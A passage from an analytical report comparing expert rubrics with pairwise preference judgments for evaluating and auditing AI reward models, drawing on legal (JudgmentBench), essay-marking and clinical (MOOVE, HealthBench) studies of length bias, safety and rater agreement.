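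To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons in which the weaker answer was longer. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude write a new good or intermediate answer that was longer than it by about as many words as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the old weaker answer had 1,000, the new one had about 2,000. The lawyers had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

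The researchers then estimated how much of the original preference went with length. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter now hurt it:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is the part of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance that is associated with length, and $Q$ is the part associated with every other difference between the two answers. $L$ is half of the drop, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 for $Q$. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the advantage. Between answers of equal length, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time.

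If the lawyers kept only 34% of their advantage over chance in the main result, their overall win rate would fall from 0.669 to roughly 0.56, compared with 0.542 for the rubrics. This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining share is 6% to 57%, which corresponds to win rates from 0.51 to 0.60, and the follow-up left out pairs of good and intermediate answers. Still, a drop to 0.56 would greatly weaken the pooled result, because a majority of 17 lawyers would be right only about 69% of the time instead of 93%.

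This doesn't show that the two formats are equally good, because length may have affected the rubric scores too. A longer answer is more likely to contain what a presence criterion requires. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so we don't know how much better the comparisons do than the rubrics at equal length.

Length may also be part of legal quality. A memo that deals with exceptions and competing interpretations needs more words than one that states only the general rule, and completeness was one of the six qualities in the instructions. When Claude had to write a "good" answer at much greater length, it may have covered more points. In that case the lawyers were right to prefer the new answer, and the intended order was wrong for that pair. But the numbers would be the same if the new answers were padded and the lawyers were fooled. To tell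 which happened, someone would have to check whether the extra text was useful.

The experts plausibly relied on length to some extent, since they made the comparisons quickly. The reported differences in length suggest that many answers had between 1,000 and 2,000 words, which is too much to read closely at two minutes per pair. The slower half of the comparisons matched the intended order 70.8% of the time, and the faster half 64.9%.

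As with LegalRewardBench, a reward model could do well on these pairs by judging length alone. One that only counted words would agree with the lawyers on about 67% of JudgmentBench's original pairs.

### Are rubrics to blame, or only these rubrics?

Yang and colleagues used a single set of rubrics. Half of the rubrics had 12 criteria or fewer, compared with a median of 17 for PRBench's legal rubrics. The shortest had only two, which is hardly enough to rank three competent answers.

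The rubrics also covered the six qualities unevenly. Harvey explained the purpose of each of the 84 items in five randomly chosen rubrics. Sixty-seven (80%) matched one of the six qualities, but most of those concerned completeness. An answer that took a firm, well-argued position may therefore have earned little more than one that listed the same points and hedged. Rubrics with more criteria for depth and judgment might have recovered the order better. The answers are public, so other researchers can test this.

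Comparisons may have had an advantage because the six qualities rose and fell together. A lawyer who noticed any one of them could reach the intended choice, whereas real documents have mixed strengths. Yang and colleagues therefore generated answers whose levels varied from one quality to another and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. It favoured the answer with the higher average level 58% of the time in comparisons and 45% with rubrics, so comparisons still did better. But no lawyers judged these answers, and treating the higher average as correct assumes that all six qualities matter equally. A lawyer reviewing a contract may reasonably care more about precise wording than about depth. JudgmentBench also didn't plant specific errors in the answers, so it can't show whether experts' preferences catch dangerous errors.

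The most senior lawyers' choices give a reason to doubt the intended order itself. Lawyers with up to seven years' experience chose the higher-level answer about 74% of the time, but those with 20 years or more chose it only 55.7% of the time. The senior group's rubric scores matched the intended order 50.6% of the time, so the comparisons' lead shrank to five points. This group had only seven lawyers, too few to distinguish 55.7% clearly from guessing. They may have read less carefully, or they may have disagreed that the fuller answer was better, as a partner who wanted a two-page memo would, in which case the study counted their expert judgment as error.

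Yang and colleagues suggest that comparisons might work because people find it easier to compare two documents than to score one alone, and because experienced lawyers recognise qualities they can't list in advance. If the second explanation were the main one, comparisons should help senior lawyers most. But comparisons had a smaller advantage among the most senior group, which fits the first explanation better, though it could also reflect the lawyers' different attitudes to length.

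### What essay-marking studies found

Education researchers have compared the two formats on student essays and generally found smaller differences in quality. Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, found that comparison scores matched rubric scores about as well as two professional scorers would be expected to match each other. The comparison scores also correlated slightly better with a multiple-choice writing test. A comparison took 94 seconds on average, and a rubric score took 119. But each essay had to appear in about nine comparisons before the scores reached a reliability above 0.80, meaning that real differences between essays explained more than 80% of the variation in scores. Since each comparison covers two essays, judging took about seven minutes per essay, compared with two minutes for one rubric score.

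In *Rubric Rating with MFRM versus Randomly Distributed Comparative Judgment*, Sims, Cox and colleagues (2020) had novice and experienced raters judge essays by learners of English. They concluded that comparisons could be as reliable as rubrics, though not in every context. *Comparative Judgement for advancing research in applied linguistics* reports that the rubric results were marginally stronger, but that comparisons were 51 seconds faster per essay. The design probably favoured rubrics, because the reference scores were earlier rubric ratings and the researchers had selected essays whose ratings fitted a statistical model well.

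Such essays may also have been easy to compare. According to *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, studies of second-language writing had mostly used texts of 250 words or fewer, by students of widely varying ability. JudgmentBench's documents were longer and closer in quality, which should have made them harder to compare, but the comparisons still did better than the rubrics.

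In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher found no benefit from placing two texts side by side. They analysed English essays from GCSEs, the exams students in England take at about 16. Several markers had marked each essay, and judges had also compared the essays in pairs. Any advantage of the comparisons came from the number of judgments per essay and the statistical model that combined them. This could explain why JudgmentBench's pooled comparisons did so well, but not why its rubrics did so badly, since both formats had about 17 lawyers per task. Correcting for strict and lenient lawyers would probably not have helped the rubrics much, because each lawyer who scored a task scored one answer from every level.

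A recent study of 450 GCSE essays also suggests that the accuracy of pairwise comparison depends on the number of comparisons. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) found that comparing a pair took 3.65 minutes and marking one essay with a detailed scheme took 8.92 minutes, almost exactly the same ratio as in JudgmentBench. With about 19 comparisons per essay, the scores predicted students' marks on another essay better than a single detailed mark did (a rank correlation of 0.74 against 0.64). But judging 1,000 essays this way would take 568 hours, compared with 149 for detailed marking. With four comparisons per essay, it would take 122 hours, and the correlation fell to 0.61.

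A simpler rubric gave the best results for the time it took. Markers chose a broad level for content and organisation and another for technical accuracy, without choosing an exact mark within each level. The average of three markers' scores reached a correlation of 0.71, and marking 1,000 essays this way would take 157 hours. Each method was tested on a different set of essays, so the small differences between methods mean little. But a rubric with graded levels can evidently do about as well as comparisons, which suggests that JudgmentBench's large gap comes more from its particular rubrics and answers than from rubrics in general.

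### Why a legal examiner might still prefer rubrics

In the October 2026 review of legal grading, Nagl accepts JudgmentBench's result but still recommends rubrics for exams, partly because of how JudgmentBench tested them. Real answers differ in which legal issues they address, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences, but JudgmentBench raised or lowered all the qualities of an answer together. Nobody had checked its rubrics against graded answers either.

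Rubrics did better on real exam answers. Nagl cites a study of 205 student answers from four US law-school finals. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 without it. GPT-5 did no better when it used the rubric to compare answers in pairs. This design favours rubrics, though, because the rubric and the reference grades came from the same professor.

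Nagl's main argument would hold even if comparisons were more accurate. German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for a grade, and examiners must reconsider the grade if a candidate raises substantiated objections. With a rubric, the candidate can argue that a criterion penalises a defensible solution or that the examiner overlooked a passage. A candidate who learns that an answer lost most of its comparisons has nothing specific to dispute, and the same answer could do better against a weaker group. Nagl therefore considers comparisons, as currently used in research, more suitable for ranking AI models than for exams. Comparisons with a stated reason for each criterion might answer this objection, but they remain untested.

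Developers who audit a reward model need to know what to fix. In JudgmentBench, rubric scores made problems easier to diagnose than the pairwise comparisons did. Yang and colleagues used scores they already had to trace the rubrics' weak results to tied criteria, and GPT-5.4's weak results to its deductions. To learn how much the comparisons depended on length, they had to generate new answers and collect 300 more judgments, and even then they couldn't tell whether the lawyers had rewarded substance or padding.

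## Do expert preferences track the errors that matter most?

When clinicians see a difference in safety between two answers, they nearly always prefer the safer one. But the model that ranks first based on their choices can still give harmful answers often, because each choice records only which answer was better. Most of the evidence comes from *Preferred, Not Safer*, an August 2026 study from the Swiss university EPFL. The paper argues that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety, but its data support a narrower conclusion. The evidence covers experts and the AI models whose answers they judged, and doesn't include a test of a reward model.

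### The EPFL study

The data come from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians judge AI models' answers to clinical questions without knowing which model wrote them. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models. They also gave more than 376,000 ratings, from −2 to +2, on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations). The researchers count a rating of −1 or −2 as a failure because such an answer could, at a minimum, mislead its reader. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an earlier version of the study by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, made the same argument from 18,685 comparisons.

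GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most preferred model by Bradley-Terry score, but clinicians gave it a failing mark for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Preferred answers also tended to be longer than rejected ones, and surface features such as length predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than their own safety ratings did.

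Failures were also concentrated in certain specialties. On accuracy or harmlessness, clinicians failed 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and 38.2% of answers in pathology, but only 3.6% in reproductive health. The ECG questions required models to read images, so the high failure rate mostly reflects how badly models of the time read them. A cardiologist would not see this weakness in a single ranking across all specialties.

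### What clinicians chose when safety differed

The researchers had complete data for 5,168 comparisons (about 19% of the total), including ratings of both answers by the clinician who chose between them. They report that in 46.0% of these comparisons, the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, and that such votes carry "no positive safety signal". But the clinician rated the chosen answer as less harmless in only 4.0% of the comparisons. In the other 42.0%, the two ratings were equal.

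When two answers have equal safety ratings, something other than safety has to decide the clinician's vote, so the vote isn't evidence of whether the clinician cares about safety. Leaving out these ties gives a better measure of how often preferences follow safety.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated lower | Votes matching the rating, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
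| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

In 80.2% of the votes, the chosen answer also had a higher rating on at least one of these criteria. Individual votes therefore probably do not ignore safety, at least as the same clinicians rated it.

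About 206 votes (4.0%) contradicted the ratings, but the published rates don't separate minor contradictions, such as preferring an answer rated +1 to one rated +2, from serious ones, such as preferring a −2 to a +2. Because choosing a harmful answer over a harmless one always contradicts the ratings, clinicians did so in at most 4.0% of these votes. The rate may differ in the other 81% of comparisons, since this subset includes only those with complete data.

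### How much did surface features matter?

To see what drove the choices, the researchers fitted several statistical models that predict which answer a clinician will prefer. One used only differences in rated accuracy and harmlessness. Another used differences in length, rated clarity and rated completeness, which the researchers call surface features. They measured each model's success with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$,

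$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the clinicians' choices under the fitted model and $\ell_0$ is the log-likelihood under a model that uses no features. The value is 0 when the features don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become certain and correct. It was 0.551 for the safety ratings and 0.588 for the surface features.

These pseudo-$R^2$ values are easier to interpret as probabilities. Without any features, a model can do no better here than give each answer a 50% chance. For a fitted model, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the clinicians' actual choices is $0.5^{\,1-R^2}$. This is 73% for the safety ratings and 75% for the surface features, a difference too small to show that clinicians put presentation ahead of safety.

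The safety and surface features also overlap a lot. All features together reached 0.731, a typical probability of 83%, but the value would have been much higher if safety and surface features carried entirely separate information. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raised the value by about 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raised it by about 0.14. Features of cautious behaviour, such as refusing to answer or sending the patient to a doctor, explained almost nothing, so there is no sign that clinicians penalise caution. But refusals were rare, which makes such an effect hard to detect.

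The label "surface" is misleading too, because clinicians themselves judged completeness and clarity, and completeness often affects safety. For example, an answer about chest pain that doesn't mention emergency care is dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which measured harmful errors in AI advice on clinical consultations, most of the severe errors were omissions. Similarly, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that 89% of the accuracy points that AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, lost on physicians' rubrics were for missing content and 11% were for stated errors. The researchers would need to test length separately to find out how much appearance alone affected the votes.

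Findings on length differ across other studies of physicians. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences through a website where clinicians submit their own questions and compare two models' answers. The preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. But length no longer had a clear effect once the researchers accounted for formatting and for which models wrote the answers. Adjusting for style hardly changed the models' scores (a correlation of 0.96), though bold text did have an effect.

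Asking experts about accuracy separately may not remove the influence of length. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers in their own specialty and chose between them separately on accuracy, completeness and three other dimensions. Each of the four AI systems won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. As with the lawyers' preference for longer documents, we can't tell from the votes alone whether the longer answers were better.

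### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. A clinician who likes an answer because it is clear may also rate it as safer without checking the doses. In the EPFL study, the same clinician cast the vote and gave the ratings, so a halo effect could have produced some of the 93% agreement between them. It could also have inflated the importance of the surface features, which include that clinician's ratings of clarity and completeness.

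Answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also scored lower on every other criterion, including clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if clinicians judged each criterion separately, because an answer based on the wrong diagnosis will usually contain poor reasoning and unjustified certainty as well.

Further data from MOOVE suggest that the ratings did not simply follow the votes. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) examined 576 pairs on which all the reviewing clinicians made the same overall choice. If liking an answer had simply led clinicians to rate it as safer, they should also have agreed closely on which answer was safer. But their agreement on safety had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.306, compared with 0.615 on which answer better fitted the clinical setting. A weak halo effect remains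 possible, and the low agreement could also mean that the safety ratings were noisy.

Clinicians can even rate one source's answers higher without choosing them more often. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors compared answers from AMIE, Google's medical AI system, with answers written by the ophthalmologists who had devised the cases. Three doctors judged each of 100 cases without knowing the source of either answer. They first chose the better answer, then rated both on five criteria. They chose AMIE's answer 52.7% of the time, indistinguishable from an even split, but rated AMIE clearly higher on all five criteria. They judged its suggested investigations comprehensive and appropriate in 88.7% of ratings, for example, against 56.0% for the human answers.

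The likely explanation is that the scale rewarded thorough answers, while some of the doctors wanted more focused ones. Its marks for investigations explicitly penalised plans for missing tests but not for including too many. The doctors complained of long lists of diagnoses and asked AMIE to separate essential tests from optional ones. The three consultants, the most senior group, chose AMIE's answer only 36% of the time, compared with 67% for the three residents. With so few doctors in each group, the difference may reflect personal taste as much as seniority. Still, the preferences seem to reflect a lack of focus in AMIE's answers that the ratings did not capture.

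A cleaner test of the halo effect would compare one clinician's vote with another clinician's safety rating of the same answers. MOOVE already has the data for this, since at least two clinicians reviewed 1,325 of its pairs. If the 93% fell sharply, the cause could be the halo effect or ordinary disagreement about safety, so the drop would have to be compared with how much two clinicians' safety ratings differ.

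### Does the ranking follow failure rates?

Even if individual votes reflect safety, the overall ranking of models may not. The EPFL researchers plot each model's preference rank against its harmlessness failure rate, and their chart reports a rank correlation of −0.64 and an ordinary correlation of −0.61. But when calculated from the Bradley-Terry scores and harmlessness failure rates in their table of 12 models, both correlations are about −0.06. For accuracy failures, the rank correlation is about −0.08.

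The sign of the printed figure, −0.64, is also confusing. If the researchers measured preference by Bradley-Terry score, it would mean that more popular models failed less often, which would undermine their thesis. If they used rank, with the most popular model as number 1, it would mean that more popular models failed more often. The table supports neither reading. Its correlation of −0.06 suggests no relationship, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, which is too wide to rule one out.

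Other figures in the study are also inconsistent. The text describes some of the most preferred models as having negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy, but the only negative average in the table is for the accuracy of QwenVL Max, which ranks ninth. A separate analysis gives harmlessness failure rates of 22.0% on short cases and 36.9% on long ones, although no model in the table has a rate above 18.0%, and an average across models can't exceed the highest model's rate. The researchers may have used different ratings or a different definition in that analysis, or the thirteenth model, which the table omits, may have been far worse than the others.

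The comparison of 18.0% with 7.2%, which the researchers use to show what a preference ranking can miss, is also weaker evidence than it first seems. The model with the lower rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they describe as "more conservative", was the second most preferred of the 12. Its Bradley-Terry score was 0.73, against 0.82 for GPT-OSS, and their confidence intervals overlap. With a difference of 0.09, GPT-OSS should win only about 52% of comparisons between them. The third most preferred model, DeepSeek-Chat, had the lowest harmlessness failure rate, at 5.0%. Clinicians therefore didn't systematically favour dangerous models, but their votes barely separated two models with very different failure rates.

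The models also faced different questions, as the researchers acknowledge. Five of the 12 interpreted ECG images, and their failure rates on those tasks ranged from 34.8% to 53.3%. All five had overall accuracy failure rates above 26%, while none of the other seven exceeded 18.4%. Differences in question difficulty would weaken the correlation even if clinicians always chose the more accurate answer. A model that receives harder questions fails more often, but so do its opponents on the same questions, so its chance of winning may hardly change.

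### Why safe choices can produce an unsafe ranking

Expert preferences compare answers with each other, so they don't measure how often a model fails. Even if clinicians rejected every harmful answer that was paired with a safe one, the model that causes more harm could still rank first.

Take GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and assume that they answer the same questions and fail independently at their reported rates of 18.0% and 7.2%. In about 17% of comparisons, only the GPT-OSS answer would be harmful, and clinicians would always reject it. In about 6%, only the Gemini answer would be harmful, and GPT-OSS would win. In the remaining 77%, both answers would be safe or both harmful, so the clinicians would decide on other grounds. If GPT-OSS won 60% of those by being more detailed or better organised, its overall win rate would be

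$$0.06 + 0.77 \times 0.60 \approx 0.52$$

This matches the win rate that the Bradley-Terry scores imply. GPT-OSS comes out ahead even though the harmless answer won every vote in which only one answer was harmful. It wins because those votes are a minority and each counts the same as a vote about wording.

Failures that both answers share don't affect the ranking. Clinicians rated 86.9% of the ECG answers as inaccurate. If failures were independent, both answers would be inaccurate in about three-quarters of ECG comparisons, yet a forced choice would still produce a winner each time. MedArena partly avoids this by letting clinicians choose "neither". One clinician commented that both answers had misidentified a brain specimen, one of them as liver. Wu and colleagues still warn that their rankings may favour persuasive but incorrect answers.

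A reward model trained on preferences has the same problem. If a chatbot writes eight dangerous answers to an ECG question, even a reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy can only identify the least dangerous one, and training will make answers like it more common. An audit would therefore also have to check whether the reward model's highest-scoring answers are acceptable to experts.

Training on clinicians' judgments may still make a model safer. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, describes a MOOVE project that used clinicians' evaluations to improve a medical model, and reports gains over the original version on 11 dimensions, including safety. But an improvement over an earlier version doesn't tell the hospital how many answers are still unsafe. Similarly, the specialised medical tool OpenEvidence did best on accuracy in the comparisons by Feng and colleagues, where its share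 of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. That margin doesn't show how many of its answers were wrong. (OpenEvidence also ran the survey for the researchers, and just over half of the physicians had accounts with it.)

Researchers can answer this question directly with absolute measures. *First, do NOHARM* reports potentially severe errors in the models' advice in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. It also calculates that taking no action could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model did better than doing nothing.

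But an absolute rating can also miss errors if the question is too broad. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, a general check found no incorrect information in 93.4% of AI Overviews. For 2,065 questions, however, physicians had specified an inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and AI Overviews made such a claim in 22.2% of those cases. One example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A marker who reads for general accuracy may not notice this error, while a marker given an absence criterion that names it knows to look for it. The harmlessness ratings on MOOVE are also broad judgments, so the true failure rates may be higher than reported.

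### Can the ratings correct the votes?

The EPFL researchers propose a ranking that takes safety into account. When a clinician prefers one answer but rates the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers reverse the vote and recalculate the Bradley-Terry scores. This changes the rank of several models.

This correction assumes that the rating is right and the vote wrong. Sometimes that is reasonable, for example if a clinician preferred a well-written answer and then noticed an overdose while rating it. But clinicians can also make mistakes when they rate. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians' agreement on whether a clinical error was present had a kappa of only 0.260. The correction can also hide what doctors preferred. In the ophthalmology study, reversing the doctors' votes to match their ratings would have turned an even result into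 a clear win for AMIE and largely removed the consultants' preference for focused answers.

The rule also takes no account of how large a difference is. Suppose a clinician chooses an answer that is two points better on accuracy and one point worse on harmlessness. The rule reverses the vote, even though the clinician's choice also has the higher total score. Reversing it might be defensible if the one point separated a safe answer from a dangerous one, but the rule does the same for a drop from +2 to +1.

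In the subset with complete data, the rule would reverse between 4.0% and 6.1% of votes, depending on how often the contradictions on harmlessness and accuracy occur in the same vote. It doesn't change the other votes, even when both answers are harmful. If a clinician rates one answer −1 and the other −2 and chooses the first, the vote agrees with the ratings, so the model that wrote the first answer still gets a win. The rule therefore can't replace a separate report of how often each model fails, which the researchers also recommend.

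## How far do experts agree with one another under each format?

Neither format has clearly produced more agreement among experts so far. Two physicians who mark the same answer against the same HealthBench criterion agree about 78% of the time, while two who compare the same pair of medical answers agree about 60 to 70% of the time. Most of this gap disappears after correcting for chance agreement, which is more likely in HealthBench because most answers meet most criteria. The evidence comes from experts' own judgments, except in one study where a language model applied rubrics written by clinicians.

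### Marking the same criteria

In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of disagreement in the physicians' 60,896 marks on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. Usually two physicians marked each pairing of an answer with a criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairings.

Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the marks, which means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Leaving out the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in the marks, because answers meet some criteria far more often than others. But the criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

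Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as disagreement that depends on the case. This overstates disagreement because their model had no separate term for the answer. If one answer to a patient with chest pain includes advice to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians who agree with each other will still mark the answers differently. The split rate allows a rough estimate of this effect. With two physicians per case, the variance from disagreement is half the split rate, or about 0.113. The total variance of marks that are "met" 77% of the time is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. Disagreement therefore makes up about 64% of the variation, and roughly 20 of the 81.8 percentage points reflect real differences between answers.

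No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't show whether physicians disagree because they hold different opinions or because each is inconsistent. Inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Having more physicians mark each case would average out this inconsistency, but it wouldn't resolve differences of opinion.

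### Borderline answers and missing information

Physicians agreed most on answers that were clearly good or clearly bad, and least on those in between. They disagreed in 1.9% of cases when more than 94% of the marks were "met", and in 38.5% when fewer than half were.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Every split between two physicians includes one "not met" mark, so if 94% of the marks are "met", at most 12% of cases can be splits. If half the marks are "met", every case could be a split. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis with a measure of quality that left out the case in question. The pattern remained, but it explained only 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%. If the remaining effect is real, expert marks are least dependable on borderline answers, where auditors most need them.

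Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians split in 13.2% of cases when the conversation contained no uncertainty, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical (the evidence itself was unsettled), and 28.0% when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. Compared with conversations that contained no uncertainty, the odds ratio for a split was 2.55 when information was missing or ambiguous and 1.01 when the uncertainty was purely medical.

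A likely explanation is that when medicine has no settled view, physicians can still agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. But when a patient hasn't mentioned her other medicines, each physician has to make an assumption, and the same advice may be safe under one assumption and dangerous under another. The groups of conversations may also have had different criteria, some harder to mark, and the analysis doesn't appear to adjust for this. In any case, the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation.

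Adding the missing facts to each conversation would probably raise agreement, but it would make HealthBench a worse test, because asking for missing information is one of the skills it measures. Criteria about seeking context had the highest split rate of its seven groups, at 30.0%.

### Yes-or-no criteria and rating scales

Many medical evaluations use rating scales rather than yes-or-no criteria. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), a review of 71 health care studies, found that experts commonly rated answers on five-point Likert scales, for example from "very poor" to "very good". Most panels had five members or fewer.

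Google researchers compared two ways of rating answers to questions about metabolic health, which includes diabetes and obesity. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how they broke each broad Likert-scale rating into many narrow yes-or-no questions. This significantly raised agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between raters. The full list of questions took human raters too long, so the researchers kept only those relevant to each answer. This cut the time by more than half and made the method faster than the Likert scale, while agreement stayed similar.

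The yes-or-no format may not fully explain the higher agreement. Averaging many questions also gives a more reliable score than a single rating. And two physicians who rate an answer "fair" and "good" on a five-point scale disagree, but both might answer "yes" to a simpler question. Nagl warns that coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. Google's researchers did find that yes-or-no scores fell more reliably than Likert scores when they removed a participant's health data from the prompt. But an automated rater did the scoring, and questions about the use of personal data are well suited to detecting that change.

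In law, too, a detailed marking scheme seems to help experts agree. Nagl reports that on a German mock exam, markers' grades for the same script were 5.25 points apart without a scheme and 2.94 with one. Lawyers using lawyer-written yes-or-no criteria for legal research had a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Lawyers using JudgmentBench's rubrics agreed less, with a reliability of 0.44.

Agreement also depends on what the experts have to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether five small models had answered clinical questions correctly, and how difficult the questions were. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.598 for correctness and 0.208 for difficulty.

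### Deciding what belongs in the rubric

The physicians in HealthBench applied an existing list of criteria, so how far they agreed doesn't show whether they would have written the same list. PRBench's high approval rate has the same limit, since it is easier to accept a reasonable criterion than to think of it independently.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, give a better idea of how far rubric writers agree. They studied Hyperscribe, software that turns recorded medical consultations into notes. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians each wrote a rubric independently, and a language model scored the same ten notes with each rubric. The researchers compared the two resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of notes that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

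The median tau between the two rubrics' rankings was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions of the software and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three. Ignoring ties, the two rubrics ordered about 74 to 79% of pairs the same way for the earlier versions and about 69 to 72% for the later ones. Repeated scoring with the same rubric gave nearly identical results, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the rubrics.

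Shah and colleagues attribute the later drop to better notes. The median score had risen from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. When two notes are close to full marks, a minor difference between rubrics can reverse their order, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the clinicians had become less consistent.

The study probably overstates how often clinicians would agree if they wrote rubrics freely. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and another on not repeating the patient's chart, and the median rubric had only five criteria. Clinicians could also begin with a draft that the researchers supplied. Finally, each author picked the best and worst notes from a small set, and the researchers accepted the rubric only if it consistently gave the best note a higher score than the worst. Just 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed, though some of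 the failures may have been early drafts. Experts evidently find it hard to write down criteria that reproduce even their own preferences. (Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study.)

Two clinicians may value different things even if they rank a set of notes identically. Shah and colleagues point out that one rubric might give points for an accurate medication list and another for a clear treatment plan, yet the two could produce the same ranking if the better notes had both features.

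According to Nagl, three examiners' scores on a Thai bar exam had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.36 overall, but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. A rubric can therefore produce high agreement by settling a dispute in advance, though the markers may still disagree about the underlying question.

### Comparing answers

On the 18 pairs of answers that all six physicians in *MedSonor* judged, two physicians made the same choice 59.6% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 46.0% to 73.8%). All six agreed on only four pairs. More experience didn't clearly improve agreement. The two attending physicians agreed on nine of their 17 shared comparisons (52.9%), though that is a small sample.

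Experts agree more often in some other studies. The three physicians who re-judged chatbot preferences for Lyu and colleagues agreed on about 70% of pairs on average. *ResearchQA* (2025), a test of answers to scholarly questions in 75 fields, reports 84% agreement among experts. However, that figure is for a two-way label based on the experts' most common choice, whereas MedSonor's figure also counts disagreements over ties.

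Research on comparative judgement, the method of ranking items through many pairwise comparisons, reports much higher numbers. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 datasets, about three-quarters of them from education. The median scale separation reliability was 0.91. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in the fitted scores reflects real differences between items:

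$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

$SD^2$ is the variance of the Bradley-Terry scores, and $MSE$ is the average squared error in estimating them.

Kinnear and colleagues also split the judges into two random groups, calculated scores from each group and correlated them. The median correlation was 0.79, which is lower mainly because each group made only half the comparisons. The usual correction for halving the data would raise it to about 0.88.

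Reliability depends heavily on the number of comparisons. Kinnear and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 49 education datasets by Verhavert and colleagues, which found that each item had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues generally consider it enough to collect ten times as many comparisons as there are items, so that each item appears about 20 times. They recommend a scale separation reliability of at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7, and warn that the statistic is too high when software chooses each new pair based on earlier results. Studies that chose pairs this way averaged 0.92, compared with 0.85 for other studies with a similar number of comparisons.

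More comparisons do little to raise reliability when people want different things. In three of the datasets, consumers compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams or pizzas, and reliability stayed below 0.8 even though each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons, probably because people's tastes differ.

### Putting the figures on the same scale

A reliability of 0.91 describes scores that pool many judgments, so it can't be set beside the agreement between two individuals. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how much pooling helps. If single raters have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

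$$r_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k - 1) r}$$

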